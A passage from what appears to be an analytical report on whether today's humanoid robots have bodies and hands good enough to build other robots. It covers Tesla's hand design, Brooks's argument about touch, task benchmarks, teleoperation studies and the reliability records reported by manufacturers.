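Tesla then moved the motors into the forearm and connected them to the fingers with cables that work like tendons. This allows larger motors and thin fingers, but every movement now depends on cables that cross a moving wrist. The cables stretch, wear and slowly lengthen under load. According to humanoid.guide, better materials have reduced these problems but not solved them. Hurst also favours tendons driven from the forearm, but says they "are not durable" and that owners will have to replace them regularly, like the soles of the robot's feet.

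Designers must also choose how the fingers respond to force. If the gearing lets an outside push move the motor, the controller can sense contact through it. Self-locking gears hold an object without using power, but the controller can sense almost nothing about the object through the motors. humanoid.guide reports that several leading programmes have chosen the more sensitive kind, while makers of cheaper, high-volume hands are building the self-locking kind, and that neither has clearly prevailed. Hurst adds a spring between the motor and the finger to absorb shocks and control force. That arrangement has become niche in most of the body.

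### Tesla's changing hand

Tesla is the clearest example of a company that has started production while still working on its hand. The new hand has 22 degrees of freedom, up from 11 in the previous generation. When Tesla introduced it, the company still had to finish connecting the touch sensors, control the tendons finely and make the forearm lighter, according to The Decoder's *Tesla gives Optimus robot a new hand with improved grip and sensors*. Drew's *Why Hands Are a Handful for Tesla's Humanoid Robots* reports that some otherwise nearly complete robots stood unused because they had no hands or lower forearms, at a time when Musk wanted 5,000 robots by the end of the year.

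Sources disagree about how many actuators the new hand has. Denain and Rivière write that the current Optimus has roughly 50 per hand. Instrumental's *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?* quotes Musk as saying 25. TeslaMagz reports that an international patent filing by Tesla also lists 25 in each forearm, or 50 in the pair, so the figure of 50 is almost certainly the total for both hands. Some of the 25 move the wrist rather than the fingers, but sources differ on how many. The Decoder lists 22 degrees of freedom in the hand and three in the forearm, whereas Basenor's *Tesla Optimus Gen 3 Hand Patents Revealed* lists 23 actuators for the hand and two for the wrist.

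Denain and Rivière used their figure to warn that robots with complex hands could need three times as many reducers, which are already the scarcest part. The warning still holds after the correction if every hand actuator needs its own reducer. Their estimates imply that a robot with simple hands has about 22 reducers, so adding 50 would more than triple the total.

Musk has said the hand accounts for roughly half of the electromechanical engineering in Optimus, though humanoid.guide estimates that hands make up less than a fifth of the cost of a humanoid's parts. The cost of parts is therefore a poor guide to how much design work remains. In October 2026, the month Tesla announced its first production-quality robots, its management still called the hand the hardest part.

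In the same announcement, Tesla said these robots proved that its manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product. It also expected to keep improving the hardware as output grew, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). At the shareholder meeting in December, Musk predicted that Tesla would be making a useful robot at scale around the last quarter of 2027, as MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026) reports. A factory that copied the October 2026 hand might have a design that Tesla had replaced by then.

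### Brooks on touch

In his September 2025 essay, Brooks argues that today's humanoids will not learn to be dexterous, however much investors spend on training them. Speakers at a humanoid conference that December mentioned the essay often, even though he wasn't there (Fortune, 2025).

Brooks disputes the idea that a robot can learn to use its hands mainly by watching people use theirs. At the time, Tesla and Figure both planned to train their robots on large amounts of video. They had reason for optimism, since learning from huge datasets had already transformed speech recognition, image labelling and text generation. Brooks argues that engineers in all three fields first put the data into a form that preserved the right information. Speech systems, for instance, cut sound into short frames and separate its frequencies, using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep speech intelligible.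 Nobody has comparable methods for recording, storing and replaying touch.

People rely heavily on touch. The skin of the human palm and fingers has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she drops a match, can't pick it up from the table, fumbles with another, and takes four times as long. The first video shows how her fingers moved but not the pressures that guided them.

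But she did light the match. Only her fingertips were numb, so she could still sense the forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and she had learned the skill with full sensation. One reader objected that a system trained from the beginning on other signals might find a different way to do the task. Another mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who holds down a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk, whereas factory workers often have to reach into places they can't see and recognise what is there. He also said that he was criticising training with ordinary cameras alone, not other sensors.

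Brooks is therefore making a claim about robots' bodies as well as their training. If companies were only collecting the wrong data, better data could make today's hands useful. But he also believes that robots will need a level of touch sensing that nobody has yet built, even in a laboratory, and that some of it must be in the skin because sensors in the motors are too far from the point of contact. If he is right, a more intelligent controller would not be enough.

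Sensors are beginning to appear in commercial hands. Optimus has a soft layer over touch sensors in its fingers and palm, and the newest Atlas also has sensors in its hands. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has built a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot hand copies the wearer's movements, and its sensors record what it touches. The wearer feels some force at the joints but not the touch itself, as Brooks noted in a correction. None of this comes near the variety of human touch, but nobody knows how much of that variety a factory robot needs.

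### What robots have done since

Brooks used his colleague Benjie Holson's list of tasks to illustrate how far robots had to go. Holson had proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of fifteen tasks, such as opening doors, peeling an orange and turning a sock inside out, most of which would be easy for an eight-year-old. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done ten of them, although they succeeded only about half the time. Understanding AI reports that Holson called the speed of this progress "wild".

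One of the tasks was to put a key in a lock and turn it. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that Holson had considered this especially hard for a robot without force sensing. The robot did it anyway, but it seems to have trained on those particular locks. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, has gone further and uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs. The connectors are on flexible cables, which are notoriously difficult for robots because they sag and twist. CATL claims human speed and 99 per cent reliability. If the claim is true and the robots pay for themselves, it seriously undermines Brooks's forecast that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

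Other evidence since then supports him. In January 2026, Holson published a harder list of tasks, which includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no company that had announced solving any of them. In February, Rivière and Denain assessed the job of connecting all the cables inside a desktop computer and found that no robot had tried it. That job offers little room and much of the work is out of sight, which makes it close to Brooks's example of reaching into a space where the worker can't see.

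Brooks underestimated what robots could learn to do in particular cases without rich touch. His doubts about general dexterity have held up better, since a robot that can open two locks after hours of practice may fail to open a third.

### Hooks and simple grippers

All of this would matter much less if robots didn't need hands like ours. The usual industrial alternative is the parallel-jaw gripper, which has two straight fingers that move together and apart. It dates from the 1960s and is still the most common robot hand. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. When Tesla first showed Optimus with five-fingered hands, the roboticist Cynthia Yeung said there was a reason warehouse robots had pincers with two or three fingers (Fortune, 2022).

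Simple grippers can also do more than they look capable of. Denain and Rivière note that Physical Intelligence has done precise work with them, an example of better software making up for limited hardware. They add that warehouses and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity. Designers can simplify the job too. They have developed soft shipping packages that suction cups can pick up easily, and Binder suggests attaching a tool directly to an arm so that no hand has to hold it.

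Binder's most striking example is the split-hook prosthesis, two rigid fingers worked by a cable. People who have lost a hand use these hooks to farm and weld. If a person can do this work with a hook, a capable AI should be able to do a great deal with a robot hand, which Binder considers certainly better.

The comparison has limits. Many people with one hook have a natural hand for the delicate part of a job. The hook has no sense of touch, but its cable usually runs to a harness around the shoulders, so the wearer can feel some of the tension. Binder's "better" may be true of a robot hand's range of movement but not of its endurance, because a hook has almost nothing that can wear out. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told Instrumental that the more dexterous a hand has to be, the harder it is to make robust and easy to repair.

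Even so, Binder has the stronger case on simple machines, because he and Brooks are arguing about different robots. Brooks criticises companies that promise a humanoid able to take over any manual job exactly as people do it now. He grants that people without arms live full lives, but says they could do factory jobs only if someone restructured the work, which the companies claim will be unnecessary. Binder expects the work to be restructured, so a robot with two steel fingers is good enough for his forecast if engineers can redesign most products and workplaces around it.

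That redesign would have to include the robots themselves. Building an Optimus means installing 25 actuators in each forearm and running several thin cables to every finger, which is fiddly work that a simple gripper does badly. A robot with grippers for hands would be much easier for other robots to build.

The humanoid body is closer to a settled design than its hands. Its motors and reducers are proven technology. A company that started copying now could choose one arrangement of them, put it on wheels, attach industrial grippers, and lose little if its rivals later chose something else. Building a thousand factories around any five-fingered hand of 2026 would be unwise, because the makers of those hands are still changing where the motors go, how the fingers sense force and how long the tendons last. Until one of these hands stays the same through several years of hard use, robots would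 have to use grippers and leave some jobs, such as plugging in cables that are out of sight, to special machines or people.

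## Whether the limits lie in the body or the control software

Much of the dispute about fast robot growth is over whether today's robots lack only good control software or also need better bodies. If they lack only the software, a capable AI could supply it and factories could copy the existing bodies. Otherwise, someone would have to redesign and test the bodies first.

### What robots can do on their own

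In February 2026, Rivière and Denain assessed fourteen tasks in industry, homes and navigation for Epoch AI. For each task they took the best robot of any shape, and they left out machines that follow a script or a remote operator. They looked at reliability, speed, cost and transfer, which is a robot's ability to do a learned task with new objects or in new places without extensive retraining. They then put each task into one of five categories:

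- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the skills fairly reliably in controlled conditions.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or role.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially and have proved their economic value.

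Half of the tasks fell into the lowest two categories, and only warehouse picking and underwater navigation reached the highest. The table shows four of the industrial tasks.

| Task | Category | Best result | Speed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the cables inside a desktop computer | Significant limits in lab | No full attempt; 100% success with four rigid connectors in easy reach | 27 seconds per connector | Not reported |
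| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | Positions one type of plank | Not reported | None shown |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | About 95% over one hour | About four times slower than a person | None shown |
| Pick varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99% | Close to a person's | Thousands of types of object, in a stable setting |

The furniture robot, built at the University of California, Berkeley, needs a person to drive in all the screws, and the final plank had special handles for the robot to grip. The package sorter is a humanoid made by Figure, which released the full hour of video uncut. The video is therefore better evidence than most demonstrations, although Rivière and Denain knew of no customer using the robot for this job.

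Warehouse robots have the strongest record and look the least like people. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that works in an area without people and calls for human help when it can't handle an item. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads heavy boxes, seems faster than a human worker, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. In interviews, roboticists put the reliability of such robots above 99 per cent and possibly at 99.9.

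On tasks that involve handling objects, robots typically took three to ten times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain consider speed a lesser obstacle because a robot can work twenty hours a day, which over a week is three and a half times a full-time employee's hours. A robot that takes three and a half times as long as a person would therefore do as much work in a week as one employee, and it would take about three robots to do the same if each took ten times as long. They regard transfer as the main bottleneck and warn readers not to assume it unless a company has explicitly shown it.

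### Learning from broad data

Most robots that do the harder tasks run on robot foundation models. A developer first trains such a model on broad data, which may include video, simulations and recordings of many robots at work, and then trains it further, or fine-tunes it, on examples of one task. The Toyota Research Institute compared a fine-tuned model of this kind with models it had trained only on single tasks. Across 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, the broadly trained model did at least as well on nearly every task.

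Broad training may speed up learning more than it improves the final result. Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, an August 2026 announcement from a company that develops these models, cites research in which models trained from scratch performed as well as broadly trained ones once they had enough data on the task. Collecting that much data can take tens to hundreds of hours for each moderately complex job, which is practical for a task that a factory repeats millions of times but not for a robot meant to switch jobs every day.

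Benjie Holson's "Humanoid Olympics" was a good test of how much broad training helps, because Physical Intelligence, the company that attempted it, hadn't chosen the tasks. Holson set five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its model on recordings of operators repeatedly steering its robots through a task. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of data. According to the company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the robots succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts and got 72 per cent of the way through a task on average. A comparison model without the broad robot training never succeeded and got only 9 per cent of the way.

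Understanding AI reports that the robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the ten tasks they completed. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* gives the total as eleven. The extra task is probably peeling an orange, which a robot did with a metal tool. Physical Intelligence didn't count it because the rules forbade tools.

Holson chose several tasks because he thought they would require better bodies. He expected spreading peanut butter to require force sensing, and turning a sock inside out to require a hand with many fingers. In a passage reprinted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he admits he was wrong, since the robots did both with cameras and simple pincers. A camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, shows how far the rubber fingertips or the knife bend, and the model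 can estimate the force from that. This result supports the view that control is the main problem.

The results provide less evidence about whether robots can transfer skills to new conditions. Holson told Scientific American that the same robot might fail on a different table, under different lighting or with a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. Companies that use robots still face this problem. In May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot made by Galbot, a Chinese company, pick boxes in a pharmaceutical warehouse. Galbot had to train it on every new product, although the company said this took only five minutes.

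Companies have reported better results since the Olympics. According to The Robot Report, Generalist AI, another developer of robot foundation models, announced in spring 2026 that its GEN-1 model could exceed 99 per cent success on simple tasks. It added that some tasks would need a higher rate to be useful. Physical Intelligence quotes a company that uses its models in order-packing robots as saying that success rates have risen with each new version. That company still has a team that intervenes remotely when a robot gets into difficulty.

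An average over many tasks depends heavily on which tasks are included. Stanford University's latest AI Index found that robots fail at roughly 88 per cent of household tasks, as Ticong reports in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (2026). That figure is consistent with a success rate above 99 per cent on a task that a company has picked and trained for.

### One demonstration

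In August 2026, two companies claimed that their robots could learn a new task from a single example. If this works widely, it would remove much of the cost of moving a robot from job to job.

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes ten short tasks, including opening a jar and taking money out of a wallet. A person demonstrates a task for 3 to 12 seconds, usually with a pair of handheld grippers, and the recording goes into the model's short-term memory without further training. The robots then succeeded 59 per cent of the time. Brief training on about fifty demonstrations, five minutes of data in all, raised this to 83 per cent. Generalist describes the tasks as simple and the success rates as modest, and says skills learned from a single example break down more easily than trained ones.

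Skild's S1 model tackles much longer tasks, some of which last ten minutes and take dozens of steps. In one test, staff filmed a colleague potting a plant, and the robot began doing the task itself eleven minutes after they started recording. Skild says S1 had never trained on this task or on three others it demonstrated, which were cooking pancakes, making filter coffee and assembling a kit.

On unfamiliar tasks, S1 completed 66 per cent of the individual steps, while a comparable model that received written instructions instead of a video completed 9 per cent. Skild AI explains that people intervened after failures so that the robot could attempt every later step. A robot working alone would therefore finish far fewer than 66 per cent of whole tasks. By Skild's estimate, the comparison model needed about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match S1, and it reached 86 per cent after 2,000.

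Both companies tested their own models, and both want customers. NVIDIA, whose chips Skild uses, says robots running Skild's software are going to work on computer assembly with the manufacturer Foxconn. In one demonstration, a robot installs a metal power bar and a limit block, then fastens sixteen screws. This task is closer to building robots than potting a plant is, but NVIDIA is Skild's partner in the project and gives no success rate.

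### Small errors in long jobs

A robot that succeeds at almost every step can still fail at most long jobs. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the job, the robot completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 99 per cent per step, it would finish a 100-step job only about 37 per cent of the time. It would need 99.9 per cent per step to finish 90 per cent of such jobs, and 99.99 per cent to finish 99 per cent. At S1's 66 per cent, it would complete even ten steps less than 2 per cent of the time.

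This calculation underestimates how often robots finish a job if they can notice and repair their mistakes. If a robot gets 99 per cent of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and it finishes 90 per cent of the 100-step jobs. S1 often tries again after a failure. Factories also split long jobs among several workstations and inspect the parts in between, so one bad step needn't spoil the later ones.

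The problem hardly affects some work. DYNA Robotics, a company that automates laundry folding, ran a robot for 24 hours without human help. It folded more than 850 napkins with 99.4 per cent success, according to Rivière and Denain. That is about five bad napkins, and none of them affected the next one. A mistake can do much more harm when a robot assembles another robot's forearm, because a cable routed wrongly near the start may stop the finished hand from working.

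Recovering from a mistake depends on the body as well as the software. A robot can pick up a bolt it has dropped, but it may not be able to repair a thread it has stripped. It also has to detect the mistake, which is difficult if the camera can't see the fault and the fingers can't feel it.

### Replacing the software with a person

To separate hardware faults from software faults, an engineer can keep the robot's body and give it a controller known to be competent. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, does roughly this. If a skilled operator can do a job through the robot, the body is good enough for that job, at least for the length of the test. If the operator fails, the cause could be the body, the equipment connecting the operator to it, or a lack of practice.

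Binder defends today's hardware with a historical version of this test. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used remotely controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Binder adds that this was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. His examples show that motors and metal can do skilled work under good control. But engineers designed those machines for particular settings, so their success is better evidence for specialised equipment than for a humanoid that has to change jobs.

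Companies that train robots by teleoperation run the test every day. Physical Intelligence's operators had to complete each Olympic task through the robot before the model could learn it. The robot's body was therefore capable of all ten tasks, and the software probably caused most of the failures, which made up 48 per cent of attempts.

The company missed the other two gold-medal tasks for a different reason. One was to turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up, but the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. The other was to peel the orange without a tool, which that gripper physically could not do. Physical Intelligence hopes to solve the shirt problem in its next hardware version. No controller could have done these tasks with the same gripper under the same rules, although a small change to the body might be enough.

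Understanding AI reports that the model learned to turn a sock inside out from 176 successful recordings, or about eight hours of data. That is nearly three minutes per sock with a human controlling the robot. Some of that time may have been spent on retries and pauses, but most people could turn a sock by hand in a few seconds. At least part of the robot's slowness therefore comes from the gripper or the way people control it, and the model may have learned that slow pace from the recordings.

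### Robot hands against bare hands

In a fairer comparison, people do the same task twice, once through the robot and once with their own hands. *TeleDex* (Rayyan, Gilles and Cui, 2026) describes a system in which a phone strapped to the operator's wrist tracks the hand and fingers, and a robot with a multi-fingered hand copies their movements. Seven people who had never used the system practised for two minutes and then tried three tasks.

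| Task | Bare hands | Through the robot | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move three objects across a table and back | 23 s | 74.0 s | 3.2 |
| Press marked piano keys in order | 21 s | 75.8 s | 3.6 |
| Open an egg carton, take out the object inside and put it down | 7 s | 18.7 s | 2.7 |

All seven novices completed every task, which is good evidence that the robot's body is capable of them. The times are harder to interpret because they cover only successful attempts, and the person in the bare-handed comparison worked at the deliberate pace of someone teaching the task. So the gap between the robot and a person working at normal speed is probably wider than measured. On the other hand, the novices had only two minutes of practice. Their times for moving the objects had a standard deviation of 39 seconds, so some were much quicker than others.

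Earlier work shows how much the result depends on the operator's control device. *GELLO* (2023) compared several devices for controlling the same robot arms and plotted people's bare-handed times as the fastest possible. Operators succeeded more often with a device whose joints were arranged like the robot's than with the alternatives, and the difference was large when they had to plug in a USB cable. Anyone who had tested the arms only with the worse devices would have underrated them.

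### Why the test makes bodies look worse

Remote operators work under handicaps that a controller inside the robot wouldn't have. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* that communication delays and an incomplete view of the scene make it hard for people to see a failure coming. They trained software on successful and failed attempts and had it push gently against the operator's controls whenever a movement looked likely to go wrong. With this help, people succeeded more often with the same robot, so unaided operators had not reached the limit of what its body could do.

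The operator also has to translate their movements to a robot hand that differs from their own in size, proportions and number of joints, so a natural pinch may leave the robot's fingertips slightly apart. An AI that learned to use the robot's hand directly wouldn't need to translate from a human one.

Missing touch is another handicap. In *ViHaTeleop* (2026), nine people did six tasks with and without a device that let them feel contact. Feedback raised the success rate on all six, by 2.2 to 15.6 percentage points. Moving an egg and putting a peg in a hole each took about 12 per cent less time with feedback, but passing an object between hands took 40 per cent longer. On a simulated task with cubes, four of the participants succeeded in 35 per cent of attempts without feedback, and in 75 per cent with feedback and an added geometric constraint in the control software. The simulated hand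 was the same in both cases.

*Accelerating Interactive Human-like Manipulation Learning with GPU-based Simulation and High-quality Demonstrations* (2022) found in an earlier experiment with six people that touch feedback shortened the times for every task. These groups are small. More information about force also doesn't always help. In *DexTeleop-0* (2026), novices using a force-aware system pressed less hard on average in a peg task than with a rival method, but inserted the peg less often. Experienced operators made only ten attempts per task with each method, so each success changed their rate by ten percentage points.

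Missing touch is harder to interpret than delay, because it can have two causes. If the robot's fingers measure pressure but the operator can't feel it, the test understates what the body can do, since an AI could read the sensors directly. If the fingers have no such sensors, the limit is in the body, and a better controller would have to work without touch too. Rodney Brooks's objection to today's robot hands is partly that they lack touch sensors.

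A person using a handheld copy of the robot's gripper avoids some of these problems, because they work without delay, see the whole scene and feel the forces through the handle. But, as Rayyan and colleagues note, demonstrations made without a robot don't fully capture the robot's constraints. If a person can do a task easily with such a gripper, two rigid fingers are enough for it, though the robot's arm may or may not be able to make the same movements.

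Teleoperation is better evidence of the least a robot's body can do than of the most. Unitree's humanoids performed backflips on Chinese television in February 2026 under their own control, and no operator could have directed every joint quickly enough to do that. Backflips are a special case, however, because the floor does not move, while most useful work involves objects that move and bend.

Sometimes the test shows that the limit is in the body. Researchers from Stanford and Simon Fraser University built a system called TWIST, in which a humanoid copies its operator's posture. Understanding AI reports that the control worked well, but the motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes. A controller that found easier postures might extend that time somewhat, but it couldn't make the motors shed heat any faster.

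### What better software cannot change

Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics gives the most developed argument that the body matters. He calls AI "software trapped behind the physics of the hardware it's running on". According to Agility Robotics, existing industrial robots are better than people at following precise paths but worse at work that needs soft, yielding contact, such as assembly. Hurst doesn't think software alone can close that gap, because it can act on the world only through the robot's joints, with their friction, weight and springiness.

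Gearboxes illustrate his point. When something pushes on a robot's joint, the push has to spin the motor as well as move the arm. The resistance from the motor's rotor grows with the square of the gear ratio, so a 10:1 reducer makes the rotor's effective inertia 100 times greater, and a 100:1 reducer makes it 10,000 times greater. If a highly geared arm hits a part half a centimetre earlier than expected, it presses hard before the joint can give way. A controller can make the motor back off, but only after a sensor detects the contact, and the motor then takes time to slow down.

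Physical Intelligence's results challenge Hurst's argument, because its robots used simple pincers to do several tasks that seemed to require delicate control of force. But the robots were also very slow, which is one way around the problem he describes. A slow arm does little damage if it reaches a part early, and the camera has time to capture the fingers bending. The success rates alone can't show whether the robots relied on slowness, but if they did, a smarter controller might make them more reliable without making them much faster.

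Cotra leans towards thinking that the main limit is the control software rather than the hardware, and thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. But people were driving cars every day long before companies developed self-driving software, so it was already clear that cars could do the job with a competent driver. Humanoids have no such record in factories. Cotra also treats the question as open, and says she would want to know more about touch and the physical limits of robots' hands.

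### Whether general AI brings control with it

The view that software will solve the problem also depends on AI being able to control robots. Binder expects this ability to come with general intelligence, because some remote jobs already require real-time control and spatial reasoning. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current language models from several developers can do it. The paper comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

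In one set of trials, language models controlled a simulated arm in a kitchen, with tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. Each model received images of the scene and readings from the gripper's force sensors, and chose every movement itself. The models completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of the tasks, even though the simulation was paused while they computed. They did far better when they could supervise a smaller model already trained to turn images and instructions into arm movements. On most tasks the pair still did worse than the smaller model alone, but the strongest language models helped on tasks that the smaller model couldn't do by itself.

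A simulated Unitree G1 humanoid was harder to control, and none of the models got it to stand up from the floor. Controlling its joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models could issue fewer than one every two seconds. They had more success when they wrote a program to control a four-legged robot and let the program make the rapid adjustments.

The simulated bodies stayed the same, so the differences came from control. This supports Cotra's view that robots lack good brains, but it also shows that an AI can be good at language and programming but poor at moving an arm. Newer models generally did better, although the gains were uneven. Binder's argument doesn't require a language model to move every joint, because a capable AI could train a fast, specialised controller and then supervise it. The models in these trials already trained controllers for standing and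 balancing, and newer Claude models did this better than older ones.

Software looks like the larger obstacle to reliability on the tasks that companies have tried with simple grippers, since people have done the same tasks by controlling the same machines. Robots are also several times slower than bare hands, even with a person in control, and nobody has shown how much of that difference better control software could eliminate. The evidence is weakest for the work that an industrial explosion would need most. None of these experiments tested whether skilled operators could use a robot to assemble a gearbox or wire another robot's forearm.

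A humanoid maker could run that experiment now. It could give its best operators several months of practice, good touch feedback and a factory's usual tools, then ask them to build the company's own robot by remotely controlling the robots it already sells. If they succeeded, even at a third of normal speed, that would be much stronger evidence for copying today's bodies than any autonomous demonstration so far. If they failed, and engineers ruled out the operators' equipment as the cause, the steps where they got stuck would show which parts to redesign.

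## How long robots work without failing or endangering people

A robot that could build another robot would still have to keep working long enough to be worth building. Humanoids have now worked tens of thousands of hours for customers, but their makers have disclosed very little about how often the robots stop.

### What two more nines are worth

Availability is the share of scheduled time in which a machine can work. Suppose a factory schedules a robot for 500 hours, which is about three months of eight-hour shifts. The robot would be out of action for 5 hours at 99 per cent availability, and for 3 minutes at 99.99 per cent.

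Availability depends on how often the robot breaks down and how long it then stays broken. Engineers call the average running time from one breakdown to the next the mean time between failures, and the average time from breakdown to restart the mean time to repair:

availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + time to repair)

If each repair takes an hour, a robot must run 99 hours between failures to be working 99 per cent of the time. To reach 99.99 per cent, it would have to run 9,999 hours, well over a year of continuous work. Cutting the repair time to six minutes would reduce that to about 1,000 hours. In *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*, Agility Robotics engineers Bogle and Corpuz (2026) therefore put fast detection and repair ahead of preventing failures, which is sensible as long as someone is nearby to do the repairs.

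Manufacturers want robots with very high availability because one stopped robot can stop a whole line. This happens when robots work in sequence with no buffer of parts between them. If ten such robots were each available 99 per cent of the time, the line would run only about 90 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent each, it would run 99.9 per cent of the time.

Success rate is measured separately from availability, because a robot can be available for a whole shift and still drop one part in a hundred. In Tech Briefs' *From Simulation to Shop Floor*, Pras Velagapudi of Agility says factories and warehouses often regard 99 per cent success as failure, because people have to step in so often that the robot no longer pays for itself. He says they need "multiple nines" from a robot that repeats a task thousands of times a shift, and that the industry is still working towards this. A robot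 that does 2,000 repetitions a shift fails 20 times a shift at 99 per cent success, but only once every five shifts at 99.99 per cent.

### The longest work records

The figures in the table come from the robots' makers or the factories that use them, and no independent body appears to have checked any of them.

| Robot and workplace | Robots | Running time | Reported success | Human interventions |
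|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW car plant in Spartanburg | Not given | Over 1,250 hours | Not given; the target was above 99% | Not given; the target was zero |
| Digit, all customer sites | Not given | Over 65,000 hours | Not given | Not given |
| AgiBot G2, Longcheer tablet factory | Not given | 8 hours | No errors | None |
| AgiBot, Joyson car-electronics factory | Not given | Not given | Above 99% | Not given |
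| CATL humanoids, battery packs | Not given | Not given | 99% | Not given |
| Leju Kuavo, ZhaoFeng bearing factory | About 12 | About 1,000 hours | Above 98% | Not given |

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* is the most detailed account of a single job. In each cycle, the robot loaded three sheet-metal parts onto a fixture, placing them to within 5 millimetres, and ordinary industrial arms then welded them. Figure describes an 11-month deployment, while *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, by BMW press officer Torka, gives ten months. The running time was only 1,250 hours, which is 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays, if one robot worked at a time.

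Figure wanted each cycle to take 84 seconds, but Assembly Magazine notes that the company did not say how well the robots met this target or those for accuracy and interventions. According to the published totals, the robots loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours. At three parts per cycle, that is 30,000 cycles, which would take roughly 700 hours at the target speed. The robots may have spent the other 550 hours waiting for the production line, working more slowly than planned or standing still with a fault, but the totals don't show which.

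According to Figure, hardware failures were minimal, and the forearm failed most often. It had to fit three directions of wrist movement into a tight space that was hard to cool, and signals to the wrist motors passed through an extra circuit board and cables that moved with the joint. Figure removed the board and the moving cables from its next model, Figure 03, and retired Figure 02. The reliability record from BMW is therefore for a robot Figure no longer uses. The new wrist needs its own record, which it may get at the same plant, where BMW plans to have Figure 03 sort parts onto trolleys.

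Agility's Digit has far more hours. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* puts its total at over 65,000 across customers' sites. Agility said in September 2026 that it had deployed Digit at nine sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). The logistics company GXO uses Digit in a warehouse, and the bearing maker Schaeffler uses it to load and unload machines that wash parts. But 65,000 hours could mean ten robots with 6,500 hours each or 200 robots with 325 hours each, and only the first case would provide much evidence about wear.

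Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports an availability of 98 to 100 per cent for Digit in real use. The evidence is weak, because Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, read the figure off a screen at a trade-show demonstration, and her wording mixed availability with the success rate. The screen also showed Digit moving 66 boxes an hour. If 98 per cent was the success rate, Digit would fail about every 45 minutes at that pace. Agility must have better data, because Velagapudi says the company tracks uptime, interventions and how Digit recovers from broken boxes and slippery floors.

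### Short runs and high percentages

The Chinese maker AgiBot has published the most impressive percentages, claiming in a press release (AgiBot, 2026) a success rate above 99 per cent at Joyson, with assembly cycles as short as 12.97 seconds. AgiBot gives more detail about Longcheer, where its G2 robot moves tablets in and out of testing stations. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports an output of 310 products an hour there, with each operation taking 18 to 20 seconds. One robot handling one tablet per operation could manage at most 200 an hour, so either several robots shared the work or each operation moved more than one tablet.

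Eight hours at that pace is about 2,480 products. After *n* attempts without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, or 0.12 per cent here. The run is good evidence that the robots succeed more than 99.8 per cent of the time under those conditions, but it is much too short to establish a 99.99 per cent success rate, which would take about 30,000 products without an error.

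IIoT World also reports that the G2 worked for 140 continuous hours in a longer run at Longcheer, with 99.9 per cent success. At 310 products an hour, that would mean a failure about every three hours. A robot with that failure rate would complete an eight-hour run without an error about one time in twelve, so the two results are compatible, but the longer run is a better guide to what a customer should expect.

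CATL's claim of a 99 per cent success rate for plugging in battery connectors is harder to assess. Rivière and Denain report it without saying how many robots were used, how many hours they ran or how often people intervened. If a battery pack had ten connectors and the robot got each one right 99 per cent of the time, about one pack in ten would leave the station with a fault.

The figures from ZhaoFeng, which makes wheel bearings, are more modest. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that about a dozen Kuavo humanoids, made by Leju Robotics, have handled more than 60,000 parts there in a year. They take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. At that speed, one robot could load 60,000 parts in less than 700 hours, so the reported 1,000 hours of running time are probably the total for the whole group. Each robot would then have worked for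 roughly 80 hours in the year, or two weeks of a full-time job. The article also says that the time between failures meets the required standard, but it doesn't state the time or the standard.

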